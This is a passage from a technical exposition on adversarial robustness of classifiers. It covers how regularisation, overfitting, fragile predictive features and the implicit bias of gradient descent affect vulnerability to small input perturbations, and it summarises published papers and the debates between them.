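Adversarial training gave the lowest error against FGSM, but Galloway and colleagues could ruin the adversarially trained model's accuracy by setting about 20 well-chosen pixels to white. The original model withstood this attack, and the model with an ℓ2 penalty was reasonably robust to both attacks.

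The protection from an ℓ2 penalty also depends on how the developer prepares the data. Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines on threes and sevens after whitening, a common step that rescales the inputs so that they vary equally in every direction. They used the penalty that performed best. Test error was 1.5%, slightly better than without whitening, but when they converted the weights back to pixels, the tilt was almost exactly 90°. Changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ in pixel distance were enough to change the predicted digit. Dividing each pixel by its standard deviation had a similar but weaker effect, with a test error of 1.2% and a tilt of about 86°.

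This may be because the ridge shrinkage factor depends on differences in variance between directions, which whitening removes. The penalty then no longer discourages weights that are large in pixel terms along directions with almost no variance. Tanay and Griffin conclude that ℓ2 regularisation prevents these tilts only when it acts on the pixels directly. Both classifiers predicted well on new digits, so the problem could not be detected from how well they generalised.

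### When an exact fit absorbs noise

Overfitting can do much more damage when there are more variables than examples. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) study linear regression under the conditions for benign overfitting, where the smallest weights that fit noisy labels exactly still predict well. They prove that as the number of examples grows, the excess error on clean inputs approaches zero, but the error under an ℓ2 attack with a fixed budget grows without limit. A model with the true weights would have bounded error under the same attack, because the length of those weights is fixed.

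Their explanation starts from the fact that the error under attack always lies between

ε²‖β‖² + clean error

and twice that sum. Suppose the model fits the noise with weights that have a total squared length of 100, spread over irrelevant directions in which the data have a variance of 0.0001. These weights add only 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 to the clean error. With ε = 0.1, they add at least 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the error under attack. The low variance that makes the overfitting harmless on ordinary inputs gives no protection against an attacker, who can move an input as far along those directions as along any other.

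Hao and Zhang prove that under further conditions, no choice of ridge penalty λ makes both errors small. Roughly, these conditions require the true signal to extend into many low-variance directions too. A penalty strong enough to remove the weights that fit noise in those directions would also remove much of the signal.

Similar results hold for classification. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove that fitting wrong labels exactly creates adversarial vulnerability for any data distribution. A classifier that fits a wrongly labelled training example gives the wrong answer at that point, so an attacker can cause an error on any input of the same true class by moving it to that point, provided the move is within the attack budget. Paleka and Sanyal also present evidence that uniformly random label noise does more harm than the labelling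 mistakes typical of real data sets, so experiments with randomly flipped labels may exaggerate the danger.

Fitting noise is not always harmful, however. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that when perturbations are moderate, adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy training data and still achieve nearly the lowest possible error, both with and without an attack. Hao and Zhang point out that this result concerns low levels of noise. The classifiers were also trained on attacked inputs, unlike the minimum-norm fit.

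### Why noise is not necessary

Donhauser and colleagues showed with noiseless regressions that the problem remains even when the labels are clean. They also derived an exact formula for the error under attack. In their setting, the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the labels are exactly xᵀβ*, where the true weights β* have length 1. The attacker may move an input only a limited ℓ2 distance and only at right angles to β*, which leaves the correct label unchanged.

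Their split of the error into missing and surplus weight corresponds to two parts of the fitted weights β, one along β* and one orthogonal to it. Let p be the squared error in the first part and q the squared length of the second. The standard risk, or expected squared error without an attack, is p + q.

The attacker can increase the size of each residual r by ε√q, so the robust risk is the average of (|r| + ε√q)². The residuals follow a normal distribution with variance p + q, and the average size of such a variable is √(2(p + q)/π). Multiplying out the square gives

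robust risk = p + (1 + ε²)q + ε · √(8q(p + q)/π)

With ε = 0.4 and invented errors for two models, the formula gives:

| | Error along β* (p) | Orthogonal error (q) | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker penalty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Stronger penalty | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

A test on clean data favours the first model, while a test under attack favours the second.

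The orthogonal error can exist without noise because the training data do not cover every direction. With fewer examples than variables and no noise, the minimum-norm exact fit is the projection of β* onto the span of the training inputs, and β* generally lies outside that span. With twice as many variables as examples, the projection keeps half the true signal and adds an orthogonal part with a squared length of 0.25. These are the errors in the first row of the table.

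The second row is better than anything ridge can achieve with that much data. A theorem by Donhauser and colleagues gives both errors for every λ when the numbers of variables and examples are large. With twice as many variables as examples and ε = 0.4, the best λ for robust risk is about 0.2, where the errors are about 0.33 and 0.19. The standard risk is then 0.52 and the robust risk 0.75, so the real gain is modest. Hao and Zhang describe the effect in this setting as mild. A projection is never longer than the original vector, so without noise the weights cannot be longer than β*, whereas weights that fit noise can grow without limit.

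Near the λ that minimises standard risk, raising λ improves robustness with very little increase in standard risk. In this example, raising λ from almost zero to 0.1 changes the errors from 0.25 each to 0.29 and 0.21. These changes almost cancel, so standard risk rises only from 0.500 to 0.506. Robust risk falls from 0.766 to 0.749 because the attacker has less orthogonal weight to exploit.

The same reasoning applies when the best λ for standard risk is above zero, as it usually is with noisy labels. The standard risk curve is smooth and so almost flat near its lowest point, which means a slightly stronger penalty barely raises standard risk. If the stronger penalty also reduces the orthogonal error, robust risk must fall.

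Donhauser and colleagues trained logistic regression against ℓ∞ attacks on simulated, noiseless data with eight times as many variables as examples. Lowering λ well below the value at which the model withstood every attack on its training data increased test error both with and without an attack. Regularisation therefore improved both standard and robust performance, as expected from the chain.

The problem remained when the researchers repeated the training with attacks that could not push examples across the true boundary. They tested this because the original attacks, at ε = 0.1, pushed about 8% of the examples across it and so might have acted as noise. Surprisingly, flipping a moderate share of the training labels made the unpenalised classifier more robust. It could no longer fit every example with a margin, which had a similar effect to regularisation. A well-chosen ridge penalty still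 did better at every noise level they tried.

Reducing ordinary error and reducing error under attack can also conflict in nonlinear models. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies classifiers whose boundary can take any sufficiently smooth shape and measures how quickly their worst-case error falls as the amount of data grows. Under some kinds of attack, a method that achieves the best possible rate for ordinary error cannot also achieve the best possible rate for error under attack.

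## Features that predict well and fail under small changes

Even a model that does not overfit can rely on fragile cues, so reducing overfitting may not make its features more robust. If a fragile cue occurs with the label in every sample from the source, a method that rewards generalisation does not discourage the model from using it.

### One sturdy feature and 900 weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple source of data with such cues. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is a normal variable with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small, so each is only weakly correlated with the label.

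With p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, x₁ is to the mango buyer a good gauge that is wrong on one mango in twenty. The other features are 900 very noisy gauges, each of which has the right sign only 54% of the time. The average of these 900 has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1/√900, or about 0.033, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction. The average therefore predicts the label with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 95% for the sturdy feature x₁.

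Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2. Shifting each weak feature by 0.2 towards the wrong class changes the mean of their average from 0.1y to −0.1y, and accuracy falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The same attack moves the sturdy feature only from ±1 to ±0.8, so its sign doesn't change and its accuracy stays at 95%.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this conflict. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ budget of 2η or more is at most

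δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 this is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on untouched inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack. Some inputs have a sturdy feature of +1 but weak features that centre on −0.1. Without an attacker, these inputs come from class −1, in the 5% of cases where the sturdy feature is wrong, but under attack they come from class +1, in the 95% of cases where it is right. The classifier has to give the same answer in both situations, so each extra percentage point of error on untouched inputs can add at most 19 points of accuracy under attack.

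The theorem is about the data distribution itself, so drawing more samples from it cannot remove the conflict. It also gives one reason why adversarial examples transfer between models. Two classifiers trained on separate samples will both rely on the weak features, so the same attack will fool both.

### What a penalty does to the weak features

Tsipras and colleagues also studied a support vector machine whose weights must have an ℓ2 norm of 1. With unlimited data and weak features that are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d), its standard accuracy is above 99% and its robust accuracy is below 1%. When trained on attacked inputs instead, it has an accuracy of p with or without an attack.

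They did not vary the strength of a penalty. The calculation below, which is not theirs, does so for squared loss on the example with 900 weak features. It assumes unlimited data, so no model can overfit. The lasso minimises

½ · E(y − wᵀx)² + λ‖w‖₁

where E is the average over the source, and ridge replaces the last term with ½λ‖w‖₂².

Suppose the lasso keeps only the sturdy feature. The average product of that feature with the label is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so its weight is 0.9 − λ. A weak feature has an average product of 0.1 with the label and 0.09 with the sturdy feature, which leaves

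0.1 − 0.09(0.9 − λ) = 0.019 + 0.09λ

for it to explain. The lasso keeps its weight at zero as long as this is no larger than λ, which holds from λ ≈ 0.021 upwards. At λ = 0.9 the sturdy feature disappears too.

Ridge never sets a weak feature's weight to zero. By symmetry all 900 have the same weight, and its ratio to the weight of the sturdy feature is

(0.019 + 0.1λ) / (0.9 + 0.9λ)

This ratio rises from 0.021 without a penalty towards 0.111 as λ grows, so a stronger ridge penalty makes the model rely more on the fragile features relative to the sturdy one.

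| Penalty | Weak weight relative to sturdy weight | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.021 | 99.6% | 3.9% |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.066 | 99.95% | 0.4% |
| Ridge, very large λ | 0.111 | 99.94% | 0.3% |
| Lasso, λ = 0.01 | 0.006 | 95.0% | 86% |
| Lasso, λ from 0.021 to 0.9 | 0 | 95% | 95% |

Ridge behaves this way because it shrinks weights least along directions in which the data vary a lot. The weak features share a signal, so the direction in which they all rise together has an average squared value of 10, compared with 1 for the sturdy feature. The penalty also stays small when weight is spread over 900 features, because it squares each weight. But an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the score by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, and 900 small weights add up to a large ℓ1 norm.

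The lasso penalises the ℓ1 norm directly and finds the robust solution over a wide range of λ. But a developer who tunes λ on unperturbed data would get the fragile solution with either the lasso or ridge. The lasso's standard accuracy is highest at λ = 0 and falls with every step towards the robust solution. Ridge's standard accuracy peaks at λ ≈ 1.1, where its robust accuracy is 0.4%.

Scarce data could lead a developer to choose a heavier lasso penalty. With 100 examples, the measured average product of a weak feature and the label has a standard error of about 0.1, as large as the product itself. A penalty heavy enough to exclude the noise would then also exclude the weak features, and the model would be robust because the developer had too little data to detect them. As the data set grew, the best λ would fall and the model would become less robust.

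Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear classifiers that separate fives from sevens in MNIST. Standard training gave weight to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. Standard training on only the strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. As they added more pixels, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell. Selecting features can therefore make a model robust, provided that the selection rule excludes some features that help prediction.

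### When ridge removes a real but fragile cue

Ridge does not always favour the fragile cue. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) analyses two classes of normally distributed inputs with means +μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. When the directions are uncorrelated, each weight is proportional to the difference in means along that direction divided by the variance along it. A direction with a tiny difference can therefore get a large weight if the data hardly vary along it.

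For example, suppose that the first direction has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has class means of ±0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The best weights are 1 and 300, which tilt the boundary by about 88° from the nearest-centroid direction. The boundary also tilted in Tanay and Griffin's overfitted classifiers, but this classifier fits no noise. It classifies 99.9% of unperturbed inputs correctly, but almost none under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.1.

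With squared loss and unlimited data, ridge adds λ to both variances. At λ = 0.1, the weights become about 0.91 and 0.30, and accuracy is 84% without an attack and 82% with one. Ridge therefore removes this fragile cue, because it lies in a low-variance direction, but standard accuracy falls by about 16 points. Tuning on unattacked data would again choose a λ close to zero.

Ilyas and colleagues show that adversarial training has a comparable effect in their model. It learns the true means but inflates the variances, and while the ℓ2 budget is small, increasing it moves the learned covariance towards a multiple of the identity matrix. They interpret adversarial training as a prior about which features the model should use. On their account, a feature is non-robust when the attacker's measure of a small change differs from the one implied by the data. For example, a shift of 0.1 is small by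 the attacker's measure but is ten standard deviations along the second direction.

### Objections to the model of Tsipras and colleagues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* suggests that its theorem may explain why adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy on real images. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in the theorem does not produce proper adversarial examples. Its simplified version of the theorem's setup has one sturdy and one weak feature. If the label is +1 but the sturdy feature is −1, the attack leaves both features pointing to −1, so the altered input looks like an ordinary member of the other class.

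With 900 weak features, the objection covers more cases. If the sturdy feature is +1 and the attack has moved the average of the weak ones to −0.1, the odds that such an input would come from class −1 in untouched data are more than three million to one. Predicting class −1 is therefore the best guess, unless someone decides on other grounds that the attack has not changed the true class. People decide this for photographs because they can see that the object is the same. Ilyas and colleagues accept the point and describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, in which people choose what counts as similar.

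*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) disputes that the theorem applies to real images. In the theorem's model, the classes overlap, so an attacker can turn a member of one into a plausible member of the other. In benchmark image datasets, test images from different classes are too far apart for a small perturbation to turn one into another. A classifier could therefore in principle be both accurate and robust on these images, and the paper concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

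This conclusion weakens the claim that the conflict is unavoidable, but it does not show that standard training will find the robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-dimensional case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust boundary exists. Standard training still gives weight to the fragile feature because it predicts the label, and only training on attacked inputs finds the robust boundary. A regulariser that selects only for generalisation does not favour one perfectly accurate boundary over another.

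### Separating robust and non-robust features in images

To test whether real images contain predictive but fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues first needed a definition. They scale each feature f to have mean zero and variance 1 over the data. The feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

and robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst change δ within the budget for each input:

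E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

In the example above, an attack reduces the sturdy feature's usefulness from 0.90 to 0.70. It reduces the usefulness of the scaled average of the 900 weak features from 0.95 to −0.95. Standard training gives more weight to the scaled average.

The features in a photograph are not labelled as robust or non-robust, so the researchers used trained networks to separate them. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They first trained a network adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training photograph, they then took a different photograph at random and adjusted its pixels until its activations in the robust network's last internal layer matched the original's. They gave the new image the original's label. Cues that the robust network did not use came mostly from the random starting photograph, so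 they had no systematic link to the label.

They trained a new network on these images normally, without attacks. For comparison, they used the same procedure to build a second data set from a normally trained network. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs.

| Training | No attack | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
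| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images built from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images built from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Ordinary training on the right images gave considerable robustness, so the training procedure alone does not explain the fragility of standard networks. The resulting network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. When Ilyas and colleagues built the images from random noise instead of photographs, the network trained on them was 77% accurate under attack on its own training images, 62% on new images built in the same way and 48% on the original test photographs. The drop from 77% to 62% is an ordinary generalisation gap, and the drop from 62% to 48% comes from the difference between the artificial images and real ones.

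Their second experiment tests the overfitting explanation more directly. They chose a wrong target class for each photograph and altered the photograph, by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, so that a standard network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the altered photograph with the target class. To a person, the resulting collection looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". If adversarial changes exploited only accidents of the training sample, a new network trained on this collection could learn nothing useful about untouched photographs.

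In one version, the researchers chose the target classes at random. In the other, they gave every photograph the label of the next class in a fixed order, so all the visible, robust cues were consistently paired with the wrong label. They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
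|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result for next-class labels is more striking, because a network that relied on the visible cues would systematically give the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would give about 10%, the network agreed with the true label for 43.7% of test photographs and with the next-class label for only 16.2%. When the researchers made the changes with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network agreed with the true label for 5.8% and with the next-class label for 65.5%, so it had learned mainly from what a person would see.

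On a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, accuracy was still 55% with random labels and 44% with next-class labels. The networks trained on the altered photographs learned the fragile cues despite weight decay.

Ilyas and colleagues contrast these results with Tanay and Griffin's view that adversarial examples come from overfitting and that better regularisation could reduce them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, likewise concludes that the features behind the networks' sensitivity are not just noise from one training set. It adds that people can detect these features to some extent. When asked which label a computer would assign to an adversarial image, people guessed correctly more often than chance for most of the images.

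The experiments may also help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which Szegedy and colleagues had already cited as evidence against the overfitting explanation. The forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that a second network sometimes assigns an adversarial example to the same wrong class as the first. If networks learn the same predictive cues, we should expect them to share mistakes. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the photographs with next-class labels. The designs that learned most from these photographs were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

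### The dispute over features and bugs

The paper's title led many readers to conclude that adversarial examples are never errors of the model. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some of them are. He looked for changes that would fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starts, still gave the correct answer. He added the ten networks' average loss on the true label to the attack's usual loss.

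These changes fooled the targeted network about as reliably as ordinary PGD did, but rarely fooled a newly trained one. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, transfer to a new network fell from 52.1% with ordinary PGD to 0.8%. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with next-class labels. A network trained on his altered photographs gave the true label for only 2.5% of test photographs and the next-class label for 75.9%, so it learned nothing about real photographs from the changes.

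His results with ordinary PGD also qualify the original finding. At the same ℓ∞ budget, the new network agreed with the true labels for 23.7% of photographs and with the next-class labels for 40.4%. It learned a good deal from the fragile cues but, unlike the network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on smaller changes, relied more on the visible ones. Whether a network relies more on non-robust features therefore seems to depend on how the researcher constructs the attack.

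In Nakkiran's other example, overfitting explains the whole failure. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But when a network was trained on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, changes of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels. Early stopping would therefore have worked here, as the chain predicts.

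Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to deny such cases. They distinguish two situations. In one, a model is sensitive to directions that are irrelevant to new data, and removing its bugs, for example by reducing overfitting, might be enough to make it robust. In the other, the attacker alters features that help the model classify new data. They claim that the second situation exists, so removing the bugs will not remove all adversarial examples. Nakkiran agrees that both occur, and that standard PGD finds useful features.

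Other critics asked whether the networks had really learned from non-robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that an attack can also change robust features slightly. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its link to the labels, but an attack that shifts it by 0.1 towards the target class creates a weak new link, which a network can learn and amplify. Goh estimated that this leakage could account for an accuracy of at least 23.5%, out of 88%, in the version with random labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the next-class version to exclude such leakage. In that version, a shift of 0.1 cannot reverse a robust feature that already strongly indicates the original class.

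In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the result of Ilyas and colleagues depends on adversarial changes. He trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still classified the original test set well above chance. He regards the earlier result as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues accept the comparison but think it supports Ilyas and colleagues' explanation. If a model calls a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green, its error reflects a real cue about frogs that a second network can learn. On either reading, the cue has to occur in new photographs, or the second network could not classify them.

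Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether a cue that helps with only one kind of learning should be called "useful". They trained networks on the robust and non-robust versions of the data in four ways: ordinary training with labels, and three methods without labels that taught the network to match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches or remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal signals and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on ordinary images.

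On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored at least 0.791 with every method, while the non-robust features fell as low as 0.307. The contrast was sharper on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes. The non-robust features scored 0.645 there when the network was trained with labels, but only 0.074 when it learned to match altered copies. Non-robust features taken from networks trained without labels also failed to carry over to other methods. Li and colleagues conclude that such features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of learning.

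This finding supports the intuition that robust features are better in some broader sense, but the second step of the argument still fails. A developer who trains a classifier with labels and measures its accuracy on new photographs is using the one method that rewards the shortcuts. To detect them with the test that Li and colleagues propose, the developer would also have to train the network for other tasks.

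Li and colleagues also challenge the other half of the evidence, the robustness that came from ordinary training on the "robust" images. They tested it with AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks. Accuracy was about 19% with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured, and 12% with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The ℓ∞ test is harsher because changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 0.87. In a comparison across the four ways of learning, the lowest robust accuracy was 0.23%. Li and colleagues infer that changing the data is not enough to make a model robust and that vulnerability also comes from the model.

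*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial examples also arise within the model, because a network stores more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with one another.

### Fragile features in medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the mislabelling experiment on five collections of medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans. They reduced the images to 32 × 32 pixels and changed each pixel value by at most 4/255. Networks trained only on the altered, randomly relabelled images reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 59% on the tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on the X-rays, where it gives 50%.

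Leaked robust features may explain part of these figures, because the target labels were random. Mouton and colleagues did not run the next-class version, which would have controlled for this.

They also compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones on untouched, attacked and corrupted images. The corruptions included blur, noise, altered contrast and compression. The table gives balanced accuracy for two of the five collections.

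| Images and training | Untouched | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, standard | 89% | 25% | about 0% |
| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76% | 46% | 57% |
| Retinal scans, standard | 83% | 28% | about 0% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 73% | 61% | 59% |

Across the five collections, adversarial training lowered accuracy on untouched images by 2 to 12 points. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points in every collection except the chest X-rays. The researchers had also trained the standard networks with label smoothing, averaged their weights over time, and tuned them on validation images. With these measures, the standard networks had good accuracy on new images from the same source but almost none under attack.

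The results support the view that fragile features are often useful in training and harmful when the images change, but they do not show that robustness to attacks and robustness to corruption are the same. On the tissue slides, the adversarially trained network did worse on corrupted images than on attacked ones, even though the attacker chose the worst change within the budget of 4/255 per value. Blurring can change a slide's values by far more than that, and adversarial training had not prepared the network for such large changes.

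Mouton and colleagues note that their corruptions were artificial and that they did not test scans from other hospitals. They also did not train the standard networks on corrupted copies, which might have narrowed the gap. They recommend keeping the non-robust features when accuracy on familiar images is the only goal, and avoiding them when safety matters and the images are likely to change.

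## The features gradient descent prefers without an explicit penalty

In the example with 900 weak features, the data make it impossible for any classifier to be both accurate and robust. In other problems, a robust classifier and a fragile one both fit the data perfectly, and the training algorithm determines which one is learned. Implicit regularisation is an algorithm's tendency to find some solutions rather than others without an added penalty. It helps to explain why unpenalised networks generalise, but the networks it produces can still be easy to fool.

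### The largest margin

Classifiers usually train with the logistic loss, which is log(1 + e^(−m)) for an example with margin m = y·xᵀβ. Suppose the data are linearly separable, so some linear classifier gets every training example right. Doubling that classifier's weights lowers the loss, so gradient descent keeps increasing the size of the weights without limit. Only their direction affects the predicted classes. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this direction approaches that of the largest-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. After t steps the weights are roughly ŵ · log t, where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

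An example with a large margin m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m), where m is the example's distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of the weights. Suppose one example is at a distance of 1 and another is at a distance of 2. When the weights have length 1, the nearer example contributes 2.7 times as much as the other. When they have length 10, it contributes about 22,000 times as much. As the weights grow, the nearest examples alone end up determining the direction of the weights.

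In a linear model this preference also favours robustness, at least on the training inputs, because the largest margin is the largest ℓ2 perturbation that a linear classifier can withstand on all of them. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, instead tends towards the largest margin relative to ‖β‖₁, which protects against ℓ∞ attacks by the dual-norm rule. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, also changes the preference.

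Gradient descent approaches the largest-margin direction very slowly. The distance from that direction falls in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it, while the loss falls about a thousandfold. This may be why further training often improves predictions long after the training error has reached zero.

### Accurate but fragile networks on clustered data

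A two-layer network computes

N(x) = Σ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼᵀx + bⱼ)

where each term is one neuron and the function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Here too the logistic loss leads to a margin problem, but one about the network's weights. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, with a low enough loss, gradient descent with infinitely small steps (gradient flow) tends towards a direction that meets the first-order conditions for minimising

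½‖θ‖² subject to y·N(x) ≥ 1 for every training example

where θ contains all the weights and biases. In a linear model, small weights with a fixed margin mean a distant boundary. In a network they need not.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies what this preference selects when the data form k clusters in d dimensions. All points in a cluster share a label, and the cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another. For example, suppose an instrument takes 10,000 readings of each mango, and there are 8 good and 8 bad varieties. Each variety then forms a cluster whose centre has length 100, and any two centres are about 141 apart.

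Frei and colleagues prove that a network trained in this way classifies nearly all new inputs correctly if it has at least k · ln²d training examples, about 1,360 for the mangoes. This holds however many neurons the network has, so even a very wide network does not overfit harmfully here. They also construct a robust network with one neuron per cluster. Each neuron has weights 4μⱼ/d, where μⱼ is the cluster's centre, and a bias of −2, which keeps it switched off for inputs from other clusters. An attacker would have to move an input by a distance of more than √d/8 to change this network's classification.

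Gradient flow does not find that network. For any network that meets the margin conditions, Frei and colleagues prove that one vector z, added to inputs from the negative class and subtracted from inputs from the positive class, changes nearly every verdict. This vector is a multiple of the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones, and its length is at most

O(√(d / (c²k)))

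where c is a lower limit on each class's share of the clusters, and O hides a constant that does not depend on d or k. With d = 10,000, k = 16 and c = ½, the square root is 50. With four times as many clusters it would be 25, although the clusters would be as far apart as before.

However, the hidden constant is large. With balanced classes, the proof's attack length works out to roughly 18 to 26 times √(d/k). For the mangoes this is at least 450, which is longer than the distance between two varieties. The proven attack becomes shorter than the robust network's guarantee of √d/8 only when there are tens of thousands of clusters. The theorem therefore shows how the attack shrinks as clusters are added, but it does not show that a network for 16 varieties is fragile.

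The result still separates robustness from generalisation more clearly than the earlier examples. The labels contain no noise, and the trained network predicts new data almost perfectly. If the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training example is both accurate and robust. The vector z depends only on the data source, so the same attack works on every network that gradient flow could reach. This is another way for adversarial examples to transfer between models without overfitting.

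The proof extends an earlier one in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022), which assumed that the training examples were nearly at right angles to one another. Under that assumption, a single shared change to the inputs alters the network's classification of every training example, although a robust network for the same examples exists. The earlier proof covers only training inputs and usually needs fewer examples than dimensions. In the paper's experiments, the shared change still altered the classification of almost all the examples when there were far more examples than dimensions, which suggests that the problem is not limited to scarce data.

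### Feature averaging

Neither proof describes what the neurons learn. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that when training starts from very small weights, each neuron learns the average direction of all the clusters in one class. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this in a slightly different setting. The resulting network behaves like one with only two neurons,

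score = max(0, Σ₊ μⱼᵀx) − max(0, Σ₋ μⱼᵀx)

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ add up the terms for the positive and the negative clusters.

The mango example shows why this is fragile. At the centre of a good variety, the first sum is 10,000 and the second is zero. An attacker subtracts one-sixteenth of every good centre from the readings and adds one-sixteenth of every bad centre. Each of these 16 changes has a length of only 6.25 but shifts one of the sums by 625. Together they lower the first sum to 5,000 and raise the second to 5,000, so the score is zero. Because the changes are at right angles to each other, their combined length is √16 × 6.25 = 25.

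The same attack on the robust network lowers the output of the one active neuron from 2 to 1.75 and leaves the others off.

Spreading weight across the four softness gauges made a linear model more robust to an ℓ2 attacker, because every gauge carried the signal for every mango. Here each mango has a signal along only one of the 16 directions. The weight on the other 15 adds nothing to that mango's correct score, but it gives the attacker more directions to exploit.

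Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches the averaging network after a finite number of steps. The network's accuracy is close to 100% on new inputs but close to zero under an ℓ2 attack with a budget proportional to √(d/k). They see a connection between this result and simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions.

### Labels for each cluster

A network trained only on the labels "good" and "bad" doesn't need to distinguish one good variety from another. Li and colleagues therefore also studied training with a separate label for each variety. The network learns to predict the variety, and the total probability of the good varieties is then compared with that of the bad ones. They prove that with this training each neuron aligns with one variety, and that the good-or-bad classification is robust to input changes of size proportional to √d, which is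 optimal up to a constant factor.

Finer labels alone do not guarantee a robust network. Li and colleagues construct another network that identifies every cluster correctly but still mixes the directions, and it is as fragile as the averaging network. Gradient descent happens to avoid it. The same implicit preference can therefore lead to a fragile or a robust network, depending on the labels.

In a test with ten artificial clusters in 3,072 dimensions, neurons trained with two labels pointed about equally towards all five clusters of their class, while with ten labels each group of neurons pointed towards one cluster. The pattern was similar when Li and colleagues trained a small two-layer network on the internal activations of a larger one that had already learned from CIFAR-10. This setup favoured that result, because the larger network had probably already separated the ten classes.

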